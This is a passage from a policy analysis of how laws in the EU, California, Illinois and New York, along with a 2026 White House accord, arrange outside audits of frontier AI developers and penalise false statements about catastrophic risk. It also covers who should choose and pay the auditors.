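| EU Code of Practice | Usually, for companies that sign it | Evaluators' tests of the model | Adequate access, information and time | None of its own |
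| White House accord | Yes, as a promise | No rule | No rule | None |

*The EU rows concern general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.*

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires certain developers to disclose their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. A large developer must also describe how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but it could comply by saying it uses them very little. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same model. DLA Piper (2026) finds the California, New York and Illinois laws very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois requires an audit. Neither California nor New York requires an outside auditor to check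 whether a company's published account of its safety practices is true.

### How the Illinois audit would work

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its audit rule to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion of damage.

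From the same date, the developer must hire an auditor every year to check its compliance with Section 10 of the law. This section lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, but the developer decides how demanding to be on most of them. For example, the developer must define how capable a model has to be to count as dangerous, and it can set that level high. The auditor then measures the developer partly against rules the developer wrote, as PwC did at Facebook.

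Section 10 also bans false statements, so a full compliance audit would compare the company's statements about catastrophic risk with the evidence. But the duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in Section 15, so the law does not clearly require the auditor to find out whether the company reported every serious incident. She would still check that the framework covers incidents and that staff follow it.

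Illinois's rule on evidence requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which resembles the phrase in Facebook's 2012 order that left PwC free to use an attestation. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" also names the rules for auditing private companies' accounts, which limit the use of written representations in the same way as ISA 580. If a court read the phrase that way, an auditor could not base a conclusion on a manager's letter alone. However, those rules concern financial statements, and AI auditors have no generally accepted equivalent. Illinois did not copy the FTC's bar on relying primarily on management, which would have settled the matter.

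The law is stronger on access. The company must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything it has published under the law. To protect its secrets, the company may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and forbid taking notes or copies.

To check a model's release review, the auditor could therefore demand the server logs as well as the signed forms. But the law mentions only "materials". It does not expressly give her the right to interview the engineer who launched the model or to run her own tests on it, and an uncooperative company could argue that neither is a "material".

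The whistleblower rules have a similar gap. The law protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the state, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company, but not those who report it to an auditor. An employee with the worries that followed the dismissals at OpenAI would be safer telling the Attorney General than answering an auditor frankly.

The auditor's report must describe her methods and the nature of the information she reviewed, so a careful reader might learn if she relied on a letter from the head of safety. But the company may redact the published report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, though it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. The state can request the report, but its copy is subject to the same redactions. By contrast, the FTC received PwC's full reports, though it did little with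 them.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. The violations include failing to have the required audit and not following the company's own framework. The law does not list withholding materials from the auditor as a separate violation, but the Attorney General could argue that an audit done without the necessary materials did not meet the law's requirements.

### How the EU can demand answers

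The EU AI Act does not require an annual audit of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies whose models pose systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act allows them to do the evaluations themselves.

Companies can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that the Code specifies when independent assessments are required. A company that signs must have qualified outside evaluators test its model unless the model is at least as safe as a similar one already assessed, or the company searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

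The Code also forbids companies to store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission. This protects private test questions by a promise, whereas the enclaves described in the last section would use encryption. The evaluators test the model, as METR did with GPT-5, but they may still have to trust the company's account of how it was trained. Companies can also decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, and show their compliance in some other way.

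The Commission's own powers go further. For example, to assess whether a company has complied with the Act, it may need to know whether any grader saw a model's chains of thought during training. Under Article 91, it can send the company a request with a deadline and a warning about fines. The company is responsible for the answer even if its lawyers write it. The Commission can also ask for documents, so it could request a sample of what the graders received instead of asking the question.

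If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access to the model and its source code. Tests of the finished model would probably not reveal what the graders saw, but the training code might.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". It has been able to do so since 2 August 2026. The word "incomplete" is useful because a company can mislead an auditor with true statements that leave out an important fact.

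The Commission decides whether to use these powers, so a statement it never questions may remain unchecked. The fine for misleading information also applies to what a company tells the Commission, not directly to what it tells an outside evaluator under the Code. The Act does set fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for misleading answers to "notified bodies", the outside assessors that certify certain high-risk AI systems. However, these bodies do not audit general-purpose models.

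### Checking statements and punishing false ones

A law can make company statements more reliable by having someone check them or by punishing companies for false ones. SB 53 relies on punishment. It bans any "materially false or misleading statement" by a frontier developer about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also bars large developers from misstating their compliance with their frameworks. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Illinois copied these provisions almost word for word.

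A penalty gives a manager a reason not to lie, but it does much less about things she doesn't know. In the release-review example, the company would affirm a false claim 60% of the time, and its statement raised the auditor's confidence from 80% to 87%. Suppose that honest mistakes account for 40 of those 60 percentage points and lies for the other 20. If a penalty stopped every lie, the auditor's confidence after hearing the statement would be

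0.792 / (0.792 + 0.20 × 0.40) ≈ 0.91

So a perfect deterrent to lying would raise her confidence by only four points. If fear of the penalty also made managers check before they signed, and they caught half of the honest mistakes, her confidence would rise to about 95%. Inspecting thirty randomly chosen records raised it to 99%.

The exception for good faith affects how much checking managers do, because a sincere statement must also have been reasonable. A manager who wrongly denied that any grader had seen a model's chains of thought could probably have relied on the exception before the spring of 2026. Now that Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed this error, a manager who makes the same denial without scanning for it would have a weaker defence. But the Attorney General would still have to prove what a careful company would have done, in a field with few settled practices. The EU's negligence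 test raises the same difficulty.

A company can also avoid liability through vague wording. If it denied knowing of any technique that "drastically" improved its model, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, a prosecutor would have to show that a smaller improvement made the denial misleading. An auditor's task is easier because she can ask for the largest measured improvement and look at the results.

Heavier penalties may make statements vaguer. A company's lawyers will want to qualify any sentence that could lead to a fine, and to stop engineers from speculating. METR learned of several problems because companies volunteered them, which could happen less often if every answer had to go through the legal department. Laws could reduce this risk by penalising false formal statements while protecting tentative remarks that staff later correct.

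The size of the penalty matters too. If a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue could gain $100 million by making a false statement and releasing a model early, Illinois's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation would not deter it, even if detection were certain. The EU's maximum fine for that company would be $600 million, which would be enough if the company expected at least a one in six chance of being caught and fined in full. The company would also risk its reputation and lawsuits under other laws.

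Even large fines therefore deter lying only if someone is likely to discover the lie. Auditors make discovery more likely, and penalties discourage companies from giving auditors false records. Illinois combines audits and penalties, at least on paper. Its ban is not limited to public statements, so it appears to cover a false representation to an auditor about catastrophic risk, though no court has yet decided whether it does.

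### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

In Illinois, the company chooses and pays its auditor. It cannot make the payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Those rules prevent the crudest forms of bribery, but a company that dislikes a strict auditor can hire another one the next year. It is unclear whether "financial interest" would cover a joint business like the one between Anthropic and Accenture.

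Under California's AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed with SB 813 in September 2026, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must be on a public register from 1 January 2029. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not review their own earlier work, have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12 months. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations", which the state will approve. An order by Newsom later brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

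Virginia is also considering a licensing system. Its legislature has told a commission to recommend one, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, thinks that such systems will fail if auditors compete for clients. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares AI auditors with the credit rating agencies that assessed packages of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid for the ratings and could go to a more lenient agency if one doubted that a package deserved the top rating. The agencies had government approval, but any punishment for lax ratings would come years later and would not threaten their survival, while a strict agency would lose business at once. Scholl expects AI auditors to do the minimum the government requires and compete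 on speed and cost.

Letting a company choose its auditor would affect how auditors treat company statements, because asking a manager is quicker and cheaper than testing a sample of training logs. Suppose one of five licensed auditors would accept a manager's word about training. A company that picked at random would get that auditor 20% of the time, but one that could first ask all five how they work could get that auditor every time.

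Supporters of licensed private verifiers say that public standards and the threat of losing a licence would prevent this. Under a proposal by the nonprofit Fathom, the government would set safety outcomes and license private organisations to check whether companies achieve them. Companies that join voluntarily would get some protection from lawsuits. A verifier could lose its licence if its clients fail to meet the standards. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that this would separate technical facts from political choices. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI laws, adds that auditors have reputations to protect, and points out that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. Scholl replies that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms, and that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000.

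Scholl's argument is strongest against licences that depend on outcomes, because the failures that matter most should be rare. If a lenient auditor had five clients, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year, there would be about a 60% chance that none of them had one in ten years, leaving the regulator with no bad outcome to punish.

But a regulator could inspect auditors' files without waiting for a disaster, as the PCAOB does in finance, and check whether an auditor had accepted a letter from the company when she should have read the logs. AB 1405 makes this easier by requiring auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. The threat of losing a licence would then be credible if the regulator inspected enough files and was willing to revoke licences.

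Another solution is to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. Scholl mentions random assignment, which reformers proposed for credit ratings, but says it would remove the competition that is supposed to make auditors improve their methods. A regulator could keep some competition by giving more assignments to auditors whose audit files did well in inspections.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund that selects and pays the assessors. They suggest a contribution of 0.05% of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimated at $10 million to $50 million for the top companies in 2025. Assessors would also have to rotate after a set period. This arrangement would break the direct link between assessors and the companies they assess, provided that companies could not cut their contributions after a bad report. An independent nonprofit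 would run the fund, but the Frontier Model Forum, the leading companies' own association, would help start it.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the politician behind AB 1405, accepts that auditors' contracts with AI companies can create a conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The danger is greater if an audit gives the company legal protection. Mondaq reports that under one of the new California laws, an audit can help reduce a company's liability for harm. A lenient audit could then leave injured people worse off than no audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

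### Proposals to strengthen California's laws

California may soon require more. On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered a group of experts to recommend changes within two months. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), the group is considering whether to require frontier companies to admit an approved verification organisation to their premises for regular audits. It is also considering whether such an organisation should set the standard for verifying the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file. The second change would matter more for the statements SB 53 already requires, because someone would have to compare them with evidence.

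In November the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a set of recommendations for implementing SB 53 by a group led by Scott Singer. The paper describes the law as a bargain. Because companies know the most about their technology, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies then verify their claims. The paper recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating AI, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. It also says that early choices, such as how detailed companies' frameworks must be, will shape California's approach for years.

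The level of detail in a company's framework affects what an auditor can verify. Almost any record will satisfy a promise of "appropriate testing", but if the framework promises that a named panel will see the results of five specified tests before release, the auditor can look for the results and check the dates. SB 53 itself contributes more to trust than to verification, and the Carnegie group accepts that it should not be California's last law on the subject. One of the group's writers now works at Anthropic and one of its advisers at OpenAI, both of which have an interest in the outcome.

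### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on superintelligence with Trump. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the results.

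The outside auditor must assess whether the company's controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so the auditor need not ask whether they are adequate. Gray made the same complaint about the Facebook assessments. The commitments also do not require the findings to be published, and they carry no penalties of their own, though a company that falsely claimed to have kept its commitments might face action under other laws, such as those against deceiving consumers.

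In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the commitment "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but says it leaves questions unanswered. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and they acknowledged that governments might later turn the commitments into law.

Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, is more critical. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), she points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or agree to a scope that left out the main risks. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their methods and business relationships, and independent reviews of their work.

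Schellman sells AI assurance, as the article states, and it issued Anthropic's ISO 42001 certificate. Stricter rules on qualifications could bring Schellman business and might favour established firms over research groups such as METR. But anyone can check her main criticism against the accord's text, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* also reports that the accord specifies no single testing method. One company could keep its promise by giving evaluators its training logs, while another could do so by answering their questionnaire.
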